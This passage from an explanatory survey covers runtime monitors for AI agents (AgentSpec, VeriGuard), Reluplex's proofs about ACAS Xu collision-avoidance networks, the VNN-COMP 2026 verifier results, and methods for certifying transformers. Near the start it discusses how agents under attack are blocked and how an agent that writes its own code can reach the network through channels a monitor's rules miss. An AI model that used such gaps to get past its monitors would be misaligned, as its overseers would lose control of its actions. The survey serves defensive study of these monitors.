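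False alarms are common in other tests. AgentSpec's hand-written rules flagged 333 programs, and Wang and colleagues judged 58 of them harmless and let them run. On a benchmark of web tasks with restrictions on certain users, 5 to 9 percent of the actions VeriGuard blocked were permitted under those restrictions. If the software asks for confirmation each time it flags an action, users may start to approve requests without reading them. Tallam and Miller suggest a basic check when agents read public data, a quick confirmation when they change the user's own files, and full checks only for irreversible actions such as payments.

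The results also depend on how the system responds to a violation. When VeriGuard ended the whole task, the agents under attack completed no tasks. When it only told the agent which rule it had broken and let the agent make a new plan, 11.9 percent of attacks succeeded. Blocking just the violating tool call and asking for a new plan stopped every attack and gave the best completion rate, 63.3 percent with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

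### Actions that bypass the monitor

A monitor must observe every relevant action, and the program must not be able to alter the monitor. Schneider's rule against sending messages after reading a file works only if the definition of "send" includes every way a program can send a message, some of which may be deep inside the system.

A developer can list all the tools of an agent that has only a few, but an agent that writes and runs its own code has far more ways to reach the network. One of AgentSpec's rules searches such code for requests to websites outside an approved list, combined with commands that print or write the result. Wang and colleagues consider this a sufficient initial safeguard, but say that tracking how data moves through the code could make it more accurate. A rule restricts only the channels it covers, and the same limit applies to the 2026 incidents in which agents reached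 outside systems.

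## Proving properties of small neural networks

Constrainers, proof checkers and runtime monitors all work without examining the network's weights. For small networks with numerical inputs, software can also prove properties from the weights. The standard test case is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers first stored its decisions in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes, large enough to be a concern for certified aircraft hardware. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) examined a prototype that replaces the table with 45 neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes.

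Each network has five inputs: the distance and direction to the other aircraft (the "intruder"), the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It returns five scores, one for each instruction: "clear of conflict" (no turn needed), or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The aircraft follows the instruction with the lowest score. There are 45 networks because each one handles a different combination of the previous instruction and the time until the two aircraft are no longer safely separated in height.

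The network has six layers between the inputs and the scores, with 300 units in total. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by weights, adds them up, and applies ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into 0. Earlier certification work on collision avoidance had relied on 1.5 million simulated encounters, but a network can still give a wrong instruction for an input between the tested ones.

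### A contract for a head-on encounter

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties as contracts. The third concerns an intruder straight ahead and flying towards the aircraft. Its precondition is:

- The intruder is 1,500 to 1,800 feet away.
- Its direction is within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead.
- Its heading is at least 3.10 radians from the aircraft's own, where π would be exactly opposite.
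- The aircraft flies at 980 feet per second or more, and the intruder at 960 or more.

The postcondition is that "clear of conflict" does not have the lowest score. At these speeds, the aircraft would meet in less than a second, so advising no turn would be a serious error. But the contract is weak, because a network that advised a turn in the wrong direction would also satisfy it.

### How Reluplex searches for a violation

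Like Alive2, Reluplex looks for a counterexample, in this case an input that satisfies the precondition and breaks the postcondition. Apart from the ReLUs, everything in the network is a linear equation, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm from the 1940s, handles large systems of these efficiently. Reluplex extends it as follows:

1. It gives each ReLU two variables, b for the value going in and f for the value coming out, which must satisfy f = max(0, b).
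2. It starts with values that may break some of the rules.
3. It repairs them one at a time, starting with variables outside their allowed range and then turning to ReLUs whose b and f do not match. Each repair can break something else.
4. If it has repaired the same ReLU five times, it splits the problem into two cases. In one, b is at least 0 and f equals b. In the other, b is at most 0 and f is 0.
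5. If all the rules hold at once, the values describe a counterexample. If every case ends in a contradiction, the property is true.

General-purpose solvers split on nearly every ReLU, which quickly becomes unmanageable. On eight simple test problems with a four-hour limit, Z3, the solver behind Alive2, solved none and the commercial optimiser Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, each in under two minutes. It often needed to split on only about a tenth of the ReLUs, because those splits left each of the others with only one of its two possible states.

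Katz and colleagues proved the head-on property for all 42 networks to which it applied in just under eight hours. The first property, about the score for "clear of conflict" when a slow intruder is far away, took about 110 hours to prove for 41 networks. Reluplex timed out on the other four networks and on the seventh property.

Two properties were false. For one, Reluplex found an input on which a network's output differed from the lookup table's, and the developers planned to retrain that network. The other required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst option for a slow, distant intruder. Of the 36 networks tested, 35 violated it, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous instruction. The developers decided that this behaviour was acceptable, so the specification was wrong.

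### Why no method is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also argue that the problem is NP-complete. This means a proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but a fast method for finding one in every case would also solve thousands of other problems that have no known fast method.

Their argument translates one of these problems, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. A 3-SAT problem is a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to find out whether some choice of true and false values satisfies them all. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "Not c" becomes 1 − c. A clause with the three values p, q and r becomes

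1 − ReLU(1 − (p + q + r)),

which is 1 if at least one value is 1, and 0 if none is. The output adds up the results for all n clauses. It can reach n only if some choice of inputs satisfies every clause, so anyone who could quickly determine whether the output can reach n could quickly solve 3-SAT.

The proof requires every input to be 0 or 1. If every input were 0.5, each clause would add up to 1.5 and count as satisfied. The extra units that Katz and colleagues add to enforce this don't exclude 0.5, but the proof is easy to repair. For each input x, the network can also compute x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between, and the property can require this value to be 0.

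In the worst case, a verifier may have to consider two cases for every ReLU. With 300 ReLUs, that makes 2³⁰⁰ combinations, a 91-digit number. Practical verifiers depend on ruling out huge numbers of these combinations at once.

### Bounds, lines and splitting

Most leading verifiers now prove properties by computing bounds on the network's output. For example, a verifier might need to prove that a tiny network computing y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has an output of at most 1.5 for x between −1 and 1. The network computes the absolute value of x, so y is never more than 1.

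Tracking only the range of each quantity fails here, as it did in the earlier example of x − x. Each ReLU lies between 0 and 1, so this method gives a range of 0 to 2 for their sum. But the two ReLUs can never both be positive, so the sum is at most 1.

Splitting the range at x = 0 solves the problem. If x is between 0 and 1, the first ReLU is between 0 and 1 and the second is 0, so y is between 0 and 1. If x is between −1 and 0, the roles are reversed and y is again between 0 and 1. Both halves satisfy the property, so it holds for the whole range.

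Linear bound propagation often avoids the split by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines instead of two numbers. Between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) is never above the line (x + 1)/2, which joins the endpoints of its graph, and ReLU(−x) is never above (1 − x)/2. Adding the lines cancels x and gives y ≤ 1, which proves the property. In a deeper network, the verifier substitutes such lines layer by layer until it has bounded the output by a single linear function of the inputs. The largest value of that function is easy to calculate.

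The verifier can choose which line to use as a lower bound for the ReLU, since ReLU(x) is at least αx for any slope α between 0 and 1. If it uses slope 1 for the first ReLU and 0 for the second, it proves only that y ≥ x, which allows y to be as low as −1. If it uses the same slope for both, x cancels again and it gets the exact lower bound, y ≥ 0. The verifier can therefore adjust the slopes to improve the bound. A bad choice makes the bound less precise, but it is still true for any slope in the allowed range.

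Some properties still need a split. For example, the network y = 2 × ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x) always returns 0. For x between −1 and 1, the verifier uses x + 1 as an upper bound on the first term and 2αx as a lower bound on the second, so its upper bound on y is x + 1 − 2αx. At x = 0 this equals 1 for any value of α, so the verifier can't prove that y is below 0.5. Splitting the input range at 0 makes the bounds exact.

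Branch and bound combines the two techniques. The verifier computes a bound for the whole input set. If the bound is too loose to prove the property, the verifier splits the set and computes a bound for each part. It discards the parts for which the property is proved and splits the others again. Meanwhile, it tests individual inputs, since a single counterexample disproves the property.

The verifier α,β-CROWN is built on this method. The α stands for the adjustable slopes. The β relates to splits on a ReLU inside the network. Such a split produces a condition such as "this weighted sum is at least 0" rather than a smaller range for an input. β-CROWN adds the condition to the bound with an adjustable multiplier, so each split tightens the bound. The calculations suit graphics processors, which can work on many parts of the problem at once. A ReLU network has only finitely many cases to examine,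 because it is linear once every ReLU is fixed on one side, but there may be far too many to check.

### The 2026 competition

Developers of these tools have compared them every year since 2020 in a competition called VNN-COMP. Each question consists of a network, a contract and a time limit. A tool gets 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, gets 0 for no answer, and loses 150 for a wrong answer. The organisers then rescale the points on each set of questions, called a benchmark, so that the best tool gets 100.

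*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), gives the results for July 2026. Eleven teams entered 13 tools. The main track had 24 benchmarks with 3,373 questions, and a second track had six more benchmarks. The table shows main-track results for the top six tools and for SuperSimple, a deliberately basic tool. The last column comes from *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025).

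| Tool | Score | Questions solved | Answers judged wrong | Place in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 (94 percent) | 1 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 (92 percent) | 0 | new |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 (79 percent) | 0 | 3 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 (78 percent) | 94 | 2 |
| NNV | 1,149.5 | 1,991 (59 percent) | 0 | 5 |
| CORA | 1,055.5 | 1,776 (53 percent) | 1 | 4 |
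| SuperSimple (9th) | 665.3 | 1,551 (46 percent) | 14 | new |

Only seven tools were ranked in 2025, on 16 main and nine additional benchmarks. The points for right and wrong answers stayed the same, but the benchmarks have changed, so the scores don't measure progress from year to year. Vibecheck, the newcomer in second place, is a verifier that its developers built in two months with Claude Code, mostly using Claude Opus 4.8.

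SuperSimple searches for counterexamples and computes linear bounds but never splits. With a limit of 116 seconds per question, it solved 92 of the 186 ACAS Xu questions, while α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT solved all 186. These include the questions on which Reluplex had run out of time. α,β-CROWN often needed only two or three seconds, although part of the speedup since Reluplex was published in 2017 comes from faster hardware.

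The next table gives α,β-CROWN's results on ACAS Xu and on some of the larger or harder benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Weights per network | Proved | Violated | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGGNet16, photo classification | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet, photo classification | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100, photo classification | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
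| Challenging Certified Training, photo classification | not given | 27 | 11 | 22 |
| Traffic sign recognition | 0.9 to 1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| Small vision transformers | about 70,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |

Size alone doesn't determine how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN handled the largest network, VGGNet16, without difficulty, though some of its 18 questions allow changes to only a single pixel. More than a third of the questions about the vision transformers remained open, even though these networks, which use attention as well as simpler layers, are about 2,000 times smaller. Another benchmark, Relusplitter, rewrites a network into an equivalent one in which more ReLUs can be either positive or zero, which makes the same property harder to prove. Even VGGNet16 is small compared with language models, which commonly have billions of weights.

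No tool proved any property of the traffic-sign networks, whose weights are mostly limited to 1 and −1. α,β-CROWN scored low on the Challenging Certified Training benchmark partly because the benchmark was designed to include questions it had previously failed even with a limit of 1,000 seconds.

### When verifiers disagree

The organisers usually don't know the right answer in advance. If one tool claims to have proved a property and another claims the network violates it, the organisers run the network on the second tool's counterexample. If the counterexample breaks the property, the proof was wrong. If it doesn't, or if the second tool didn't supply one, that tool loses the points.

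Agate had 955 answers judged wrong, largely because a last-minute bug corrupted the counterexamples it output. NeuralSAT correctly solved 963 of 1,080 questions about a small text classifier, but penalties for another 86 answers judged wrong reduced its score for that benchmark to zero. Without those penalties, NeuralSAT would have finished just ahead of PyRAT.

This procedure can expose a false proof only if some tool finds a counterexample. On the vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 questions, while α,β-CROWN came next with 123. Ladner and colleagues don't explain the difference. ACT may have a better method for these networks, or it may have a bug. It's hard to tell from the benchmark, because its developers had removed the questions for which they could find counterexamples. ACT received the full 100 points, which reduced α,β-CROWN's score on this benchmark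 to 61.5.

SobolBox shows more directly that the competition scores answers, not proofs. It estimates the output range by sampling and optimisation, and reports that a property holds if the estimated range contains no violation. Its developer acknowledges that these answers are unsound. SobolBox still scored 84.4 points on ACAS Xu with no wrong answers, because its estimated ranges happened to be accurate enough for those networks.

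SoundnessBench, which contains deliberately hidden counterexamples, is one remedy. In the 2026 version, α,β-CROWN found 45 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 39, while no other tool found more than 14. α,β-CROWN solved more of the questions than Vibecheck, but it also gave its only wrong answer of the competition on this benchmark, and the penalty put it behind Vibecheck. Another benchmark, SAT ReLU, turns 3-SAT problems with known answers into networks, much as the NP-completeness proof does. All 14 of SuperSimple's wrong answers were on SAT ReLU.

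The organisers plan to judge results against known answers wherever they exist, and to test soundness more rigorously. They also want to reduce the tuning of tools to particular benchmarks, and to have benchmarks that track progress over the years. Their longer-term goal is for verifiers to output a proof whenever they report that a property holds. A small independent checker could then confirm the proof, as in CompCert's register allocation. Users would no longer have to trust the verifier's code, even if a language model wrote it.

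### Real numbers and rounded numbers

Szász and colleagues examined how the ideal network in a proof differs from the one people run, which rounds its calculations. Most verifiers also round their own calculations, which can cause errors, because exact arithmetic is at least ten times slower. Reluplex measured its accumulated rounding error every 5,000 steps and corrected its equations if the error exceeded one millionth, but Katz and colleagues say that this does not guarantee soundness.

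Rounding also makes it hard to judge counterexamples. Suppose the property is y ≤ 1.5. Under the earlier rules, the organisers accepted small violations of the contract's limits, so an input with an output of 1.49995 could count as a counterexample while another tool's proof that y never exceeds 1.5 also counted as correct.

Since 2026, a counterexample's input must satisfy the precondition exactly. The organisers run the network on that input in one fixed software environment, and the counterexample refutes another tool's proof only if the output violates the property with no tolerance. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool that submitted it still gets its 10 points but the opposing proof stands, so two contradictory answers can still both earn points.

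Ladner and colleagues describe the rule as a compromise, because the deciding run is also rounded. If the exact maximum of y is 1.5, the rounded network might return 1.5000001, and a correct proof that the ideal network's y never exceeds 1.5 would count as wrong. On another processor, the same input might give 1.5. A more thorough solution is to include every possible rounding error in the bounds. PyRAT's developers report that their tool does this on an ordinary processor, but they don't claim this for graphics processors.

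### What robustness around one image covers

The head-on contract describes a situation that matters to a pilot. Image classification has no comparable specification, so most of the image benchmarks test local robustness. A network is locally robust at an image x, with radius δ, if it gives the same label to every image in which each pixel value is within δ of the corresponding value in x.

A proof can cover far more cases than testing could. A small colour photo in the CIFAR-10 collection consists of 3,072 numbers. If each number can go up one step, go down one step or stay the same, there are about 3³⁰⁷² variants. A proof covers all of them, so it rules out any attack that stays within these limits.

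The proof doesn't establish that the label is right, so a network can robustly mistake a cat for a dog. It also applies only near the chosen input, and the safe radius can vary a lot between inputs. For one of five inputs to an ACAS Xu network, Katz and colleagues proved robustness at a radius of 0.025 and found a counterexample at 0.05. For others, they proved it at 0.1. They could prove a version of robustness that covers all inputs at once only for small networks.

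A small change in the world can also cause large changes in pixel values. If a camera moves slightly, many pixels near the edges of objects can change by much more than one step. One benchmark covers real camera movements, but only tiny ones, such as a shift of a hundredth of a millimetre. Another uses a second neural network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits, so its proofs cover only the distortions that network can produce.

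Researchers often report certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier has proved robustness. The best network for CIFAR-10 in the Challenging Certified Training benchmark labels 83.5 percent of test images correctly and has a certified accuracy of 66.0 percent for changes of up to 2 steps out of 255. At 8 steps, the corresponding network labels 57.2 percent correctly and has a certified accuracy of 35.5 percent. These figures describe the test images, so the user has to run the verifier again to get a proof for a new image.

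### From one instruction to a whole flight

The ACAS Xu proofs concern one instruction at a time. They don't show that an aircraft following the instructions will avoid a collision, which Katz and colleagues left for future work. The network operates in what engineers call a closed loop. After each turn, both aircraft are in new positions, and the network receives new inputs that depend on its previous output.

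One way to verify a closed loop is to compute with sets of states. The verifier starts with all the positions and speeds the aircraft might have, bounds the instructions the network could give, and uses the equations of motion to compute a set containing every state the aircraft could reach a moment later. It repeats this up to a fixed time and checks that none of the sets contains a collision. Each set is larger than necessary, and the excess accumulates, so the verifier may report a collision that could never happen. CORA can do this analysis, for instance for a car that must keep a safe distance.

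A second approach needs no time limit and works like Hoare's proof for his division loop. Developers train another network, called a certificate, to mark a set of states as safe. A verifier then has to prove that every marked state obeys the safety rule and that the controller's next action from any marked state leads to another marked state. If both are true, a system that starts in a marked state stays safe forever. In the 2026 competition, a benchmark called cersyve contained 12 questions of this kind, with two to six numbers describing each state. Three tools solved all 12, proving the conditions in six cases and finding a violation in the other six.

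Another benchmark tests stability, which here means that a drone settles at its target. The proof uses a quantity that shrinks at every step until the drone settles. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck solved all 80 questions, and no other tool solved more than nine. The benchmark models the drone's motion with a small neural network trained to imitate the real equations, so that ReLU verifiers can handle the problem. The trusted base of the proof therefore includes the assumptions that the imitation is accurate and that nothing missing from both models, such as a gust of wind or a faulty sensor, affects the drone's flight.

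## Proving properties of transformers

Language models are transformers, networks that pass one vector per token through a stack of layers containing attention. The 2026 competition showed that even small vision transformers are hard to verify. Text adds another problem because it is made of discrete symbols, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with length.

### Too many inputs to try

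With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, possible inputs of ten tokens. A computer that tested a trillion of them per second would need about 3 × 10²⁷ years to test them all.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) gives the general form of this argument. A sound verifier that only runs the model, without examining its weights, must in the worst case try every input. If it skips one, it can't distinguish the model from another that gives the same answers everywhere else but fails on that input.

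A proof therefore has to cover many inputs at once. Some researchers do this by surrounding a sentence with a mathematically simple region and bounding the network's output over that region. Others work out how a network solves its task and use that knowledge to group inputs.

### Why attention is hard to bound

A transformer first replaces each token with an embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that represents it. GPT-2 small, a language model with 124 million parameters that OpenAI released in 2019, uses 768 numbers per token. An attention head then computes three shorter vectors from each token's vector: a query, a key and a value. To score how relevant one token is to another, the head multiplies the first token's query by the second token's key, entry by entry, and adds up the products. Softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and the head outputs the weighted average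 of the values.

Both the query and the key depend on the input, so the verifier has to bound a product of two varying numbers. A ReLU becomes linear after one split, but a product stays curved however often the verifier splits the range. If q and k both lie between 0 and 1, then qk is at most q and at most k. At q = 0.9 and k = 0.2, the product is 0.18, so the bound k is close at 0.2, while the bound q is far off at 0.9. The reverse is true at q = 0.2 and k = 0.9, so a verifier that uses only one bound will be far off for some inputs.

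Softmax introduces exponentials and a division by a sum over all the tokens. Layer normalisation rescales each token's vector between steps by dividing by the standard deviation of its entries, which also varies with the input. Most verifiers bound such operations one at a time and add up the worst cases, even if no single input produces them all. In *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, Ataei (2026) calculates that, for the variance inside layer normalisation in GPT-2 small, bounding the 768 entries separately overestimates the curved part of the change by a factor of 767. Each layer also starts from the previous layer's overestimate, so the bounds get looser with depth.

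Ataei proves that the product of query and key is the main obstacle to verifying a single attention head, although many researchers think it is softmax. If the query is fixed and the other tokens vary within boxes or ellipsoids, an algorithm can find the exact worst case efficiently. If the query varies too, the problem is NP-hard over boxes, even with only two tokens.

### Certifying a sentence against small changes

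In *Robustness Verification for Transformers*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) extended linear bound propagation to attention. They studied local robustness, as in the image benchmarks. Suppose a classifier labels a film review as positive. The verifier tries to prove that the label stays the same when the embedding of a chosen word moves by any amount up to a radius ε. Two upper bounds are available for each product, and their method always used the same one, such as q in the example above.

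Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, combine the two. The smaller of q and k equals q − ReLU(q − k). With the usual lower bound for a ReLU, a line of adjustable slope α, the product is at most

q − α(q − k) = (1 − α)q + αk.

Shi and colleagues' bound is the case α = 0. Liu and colleagues adjust α separately for each product until the proof succeeds or the search ends, much as α-CROWN adjusts its slopes for ReLUs.

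The tests covered ten classifiers trained on film reviews or Yelp reviews. Eight had one to six layers and used 512 numbers per token, and the other two were versions of TinyBERT, a compact four-layer model. For each sentence, the verifier searched for the largest radius it could certify when one word changed. With one layer, the new method gained little or nothing. With six layers, it certified a radius up to 3.6 times as large as the older method's, and with TinyBERT up to about 2.7 times. On film reviews, the average time for a six-layer model rose from 11 seconds to 16 minutes. The eight standard models used a simplified layer normalisation that leaves out the variance.

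*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi, 2026) improves how verifiers bound the softmax step. Suppose each score has a known range and the verifier must find the smallest possible weighted average of the values. The paper proves that the minimum occurs when every score is at one end of its range. When the tokens are sorted by value, the lowest-valued tokens have their highest scores and the rest have their lowest, so the verifier only has to find where to switch.

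For example, take three tokens with values 0, 1 and 5, and let the exponential of each score lie between 1 and 3. If all three exponentials are 1, the weighted average is (0 + 1 + 5) / 3 = 2. Raising the first to 3 lowers the average to 6/5 = 1.2, and raising the second to 3 as well lowers it to its minimum of 8/7, or about 1.14. Raising all three brings it back to 2. With 128 tokens, the verifier compares 129 cases instead of 2¹²⁸.

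No method that knows only the score ranges can give a better bound, but these ranges don't capture how the scores depend on one another. In a test on artificial attention problems, the share of problems certified fell from 18 percent with 4 tokens to 0.7 percent with 16, and to zero with 32 or more. The tests on real data used small image classifiers that have a single attention block and treat each patch of an image as a token.

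Ataei instead bounds a head's scores and values together. His method represents products of varying quantities as entries of a matrix to account for how those quantities vary together. He applied it separately to each of the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, allowing every token vector that the head reads to change slightly, and bounded how far the head's output can move in one chosen direction. His bound was tighter than CROWN's on every head, typically by a factor of 4 to 20.

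| | Model | Input | Allowed change | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Classifiers with 1 to 6 layers | One sentence | One word's embedding | Radius up to 3.6 times that of the 2020 method; no fixed radius, so no share certified |
| Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi | One attention block, telling the digit 0 from 1 | 16 patches | Every pixel, by up to 0.03 | 77.8 percent certified (CROWN: 20.3 percent) |
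| Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi | The same task | 49 patches | Every pixel, by up to 0.03 | 92.5 percent certified (CROWN: 46.5 percent) |
| Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi | One attention block, all ten digits | 16 patches | Every pixel, by up to 0.03 | 1.2 percent certified (CROWN: 0.1 percent) |
| Ataei | Single heads of GPT-2 small | Prompts of 19 to 22 tokens | Every token vector, by 0.1 percent of its length | Bound within 10 percent of the output's range in all cases |
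| Ataei | Single heads of GPT-2 small | The same prompts | Every token vector, by 1 percent of its length | Bound within 10 percent of the range in 37 percent of cases |

The digit results count only images that the network already labels correctly. Ataei's percentages measure how precise the bounds are, not how often a prediction stays the same. We can infer little about the next token from a precise bound on one head, because the token depends on all the heads and the layers between them.

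### What a ball of embeddings contains

A small change to a word's embedding usually produces a list of numbers that belongs to no word, whereas a small change to a pixel still produces an image. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the region they certify may contain few meaningful words. In *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested BERT-tiny, a very small text classifier, and GPT-2. They found that the radii they used most, 0.001 and 0.002, were only 3 to 7 percent of the change needed to swap a token for its nearest neighbour, so regions of that size contain no text except the original.

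A larger region may include words with opposite meanings, such as "good" and "bad", which often have similar embeddings because they appear in similar contexts. If a region around "good" includes "bad", a review classifier that works properly should change its answer somewhere inside the region, so a failed proof does not indicate a fault.

For a single word, a simpler way to get a guarantee about real text is to test every replacement. With 50,000 tokens, this takes 50,000 runs, which is feasible for a small classifier and gives an exact answer without a verifier. Enumeration becomes impractical when many words can change at once. A sentence of 20 words with five synonyms for each has 6²⁰ versions, or about 4 × 10¹⁵. A proof would be valuable here, but it would have to cover large changes to many words, for which current bounds are loosest. Ataei found that his bounds for GPT-2 small are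 most accurate when each token vector changes by less than about 0.4 percent of its length.

A region can follow the language more closely. Liu and colleagues suggest combining their verifier with existing methods that draw a box around the embeddings of meaningful alternatives. Zhang and colleagues built regions from five paraphrases of a sentence and tested two attention heads of BERT-tiny. In an ordinary ball of radius 0.002, both heads passed every test. Over the paraphrase regions, they could certify in 43 to 57 percent of cases, depending on the sentence, that one head kept attending most to the same token. For the other head, the range was 0 to 57 percent. These regions still include points between the paraphrases that correspond to no text.

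### Shorter proofs from knowing how a model works

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) proved a lower bound on the accuracy of each of 151 small transformers without using embedding balls. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which calculations a network's weights carry out. The researchers trained the transformers to return the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model had one layer with a single attention head and no layer normalisation.

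There are 64⁴, or 16,777,216, possible inputs, so a computer can run the model on all of them. This brute-force proof gives the exact accuracy, which averaged about 99.9 percent. But each additional number makes the proof take 64 times as long, and for ten numbers there are more than 10¹⁸ inputs.

The trained models solve the task in a simple way. The head gives more weight to larger numbers and copies the number it attends to, so the largest number usually wins. A shorter proof can use this. Suppose the input contains the largest number m, two smaller numbers x and y, and a last number q, which supplies the query. The model is right if m's score in the output is higher than that of every rival answer. For a given rival, this lead is a weighted average with one term per position. Multiplying it by the sum of the exponentials in softmax, which is always positive, doesn't change its sign. If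 the order of the numbers is ignored for simplicity, the result has the form

A + f(x) + f(y),

where A depends only on m, q and the rival. Now suppose the model is right when both middle numbers are x, and also when both are y. Then A + 2f(x) and A + 2f(y) are both positive. Half their sum is A + f(x) + f(y), so the model must be right on the mixed input too.

The proof therefore has to check only inputs with at most three different numbers. There are no more than 64³, or 262,144, combinations of m, x and q. But if the model fails when both middle numbers are x, the proof can't count the mixed input as correct, even though the model may get it right. This proof still certified well over 90 percent accuracy on average.

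Proofs can be made even shorter by bounding the attention and the copying separately instead of going through all these combinations. These proofs assume that the worst cases of both occur together, even when different inputs cause them. The best of them certified an accuracy of a little over 80 percent on average. This figure is lower because the proofs establish less about the models, whose actual accuracy is unchanged.

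Gross and colleagues attribute much of the loss to noise in the weights. A trained network follows its simple method only approximately, and a short proof has to assume that the irregularities combine in the worst possible way. With more layers, these errors would compound.

Proof length matters much more at the scale of a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a proof that checks every triple of tokens would have to cover about 10¹⁴ cases, while one that checks every pair would cover 2.5 billion. Only checking pairs is practical, so a proof for a model of that size would need the kind of shortcut that lost the most accuracy here. It would also need an exactly defined task, and most requests in English don't define one.

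### Certified claims about GPT-2's attention heads

Zhang and colleagues use proofs to test existing explanations of larger models. Kevin Wang, Variengien and colleagues had identified two heads in GPT-2 small's first layer as "duplicate-token heads", which attend to the earlier occurrence of a repeated word. Zhang and colleagues wrote 60 sentences with a repeated name and asked whether each head would keep attending most to the same token when the embeddings changed slightly.

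Softmax preserves the order of the scores, so the proof only has to show that every other score stays below the top one. Without layer normalisation, the difference between two first-layer scores is a formula containing the changes and products of pairs of changes. Suppose another score minus the top score is −4 + 2a − ab, where the changes a and b lie between −1 and 1. This difference is at most −4 + 2 + 1 = −1, so the other score always stays below the top one. GPT-2 normalises the vectors before attention, which adds another term to the bound.

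On the unchanged sentences, the first head attended to the expected token in all 60 cases and the second in 36. With changes of up to 0.0005, the first head's attention was provably stable on all 60 sentences and the second's on only one. At 0.001 the counts fell to 57 and zero, and at 0.002 both were zero. The original description of the heads was correct for the sentences as written, but the proof could extend it to nearby inputs only for the first head.

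For deeper layers, the method replaces the earlier layers with a linear approximation and adds an allowance for the error. Zhang and colleagues give a formula for a guaranteed allowance, but their experiments use a smaller one, estimated from samples and multiplied by a safety factor of 1.5 or 2. Because a sampled estimate can miss the worst case, the multi-layer results are not proofs in the way the first-layer results are, although Zhang and colleagues describe all their results as sound. A search for counterexamples in 450 tests found none. The multi-layer results include tests of the final output of GPT-2 small and of GPT-2 medium, which has 355 million weights and took about 45 minutes per example.

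### Changing the model so that a solver can check it

*Towards Verifiable Transformers* (Somani, 2026) studies circuits, which are small sets of a network's components and connections that each carry out one task. One such task is choosing a single or double quotation mark to match the opening one.

The first transformer had about 8,000 weights and 128 possible inputs per task. A solver confirmed four properties of its circuits: they agree with a simple reference program, they ignore irrelevant parts of the input, every connection matters for at least one input, and their choice of output stays the same under small changes to the vector just before the output. Running a circuit on all 128 inputs would be enough to check the first property, but the last one needs the solver because it covers infinitely many vectors.

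Finding a circuit that was exactly right for every input was much harder in a model the size of GPT-2 small, so Somani changed the model. He replaced softmax with a piecewise-linear function, simplified the other non-linear steps and removed layer normalisation. He also replaced the attention heads in the circuit with short programs and retrained only the weights that connect those programs to the rest of the network. The resulting quotation-mark circuit has three connections and passed all four checks on a fixed list of 1,280 prompts in 67 seconds.

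The robustness check is simple because the final step is linear. If each entry of the last vector can change by up to ε, the right answer's lead over the wrong one can shrink by at most ε times the sum of the absolute differences between their output weights. With a lead of 3 and a sum of 200, the right answer stays ahead as long as each entry changes by less than 0.015. The smallest safe radius Somani found was 0.01515.

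The result applies only to the rebuilt circuit with everything else removed, and only to its choice between two tokens. A circuit for matching brackets was exact only if it kept all 144 heads, so the success with quotation marks may not carry over even to closely related tasks.

### Certificates for recorded prompts

The largest model in this line of work is Llama-3.2-3B, with about 3 billion weights. *BlockCert* (Andric, 2025) divides such models into their layers, or blocks. For each block, it produces a replacement and a certificate that records how closely the replacement matches the original on a set of prompts. Anyone can rerun the comparison and confirm that nobody has changed the files.

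In these experiments, the replacement blocks contain the original weights, copied into a simpler format. The certificates therefore mainly show that two implementations of the same calculation agree on the recorded prompts. One of the GPT-2 experiments used only two prompts.

*BlockCert* also includes a theorem, checked in Lean, that combines the errors of the blocks. Suppose block i differs from its replacement by at most εᵢ, and block j can magnify a difference by at most Lⱼ. Each error then grows as it passes through the later blocks:

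total error ≤ the sum over all blocks i of εᵢ × (the product of Lⱼ over all later blocks j)

If two blocks introduce errors of 0.01 and 0.02, and the second can triple differences in its input, the total error is at most 0.01 × 3 + 0.02 = 0.05. With 20 blocks that can each double a difference, the bound multiplies the first block's error by 2^19, or 524,288, because that error passes through 19 later blocks.

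The theorem requires each error limit to hold for every input, but Andric measures the errors only on the recorded prompts. He also assumes that the magnification limits hold for real models. He therefore claims no formal guarantee for all inputs of a real language model.

### More memory and simpler substitutes

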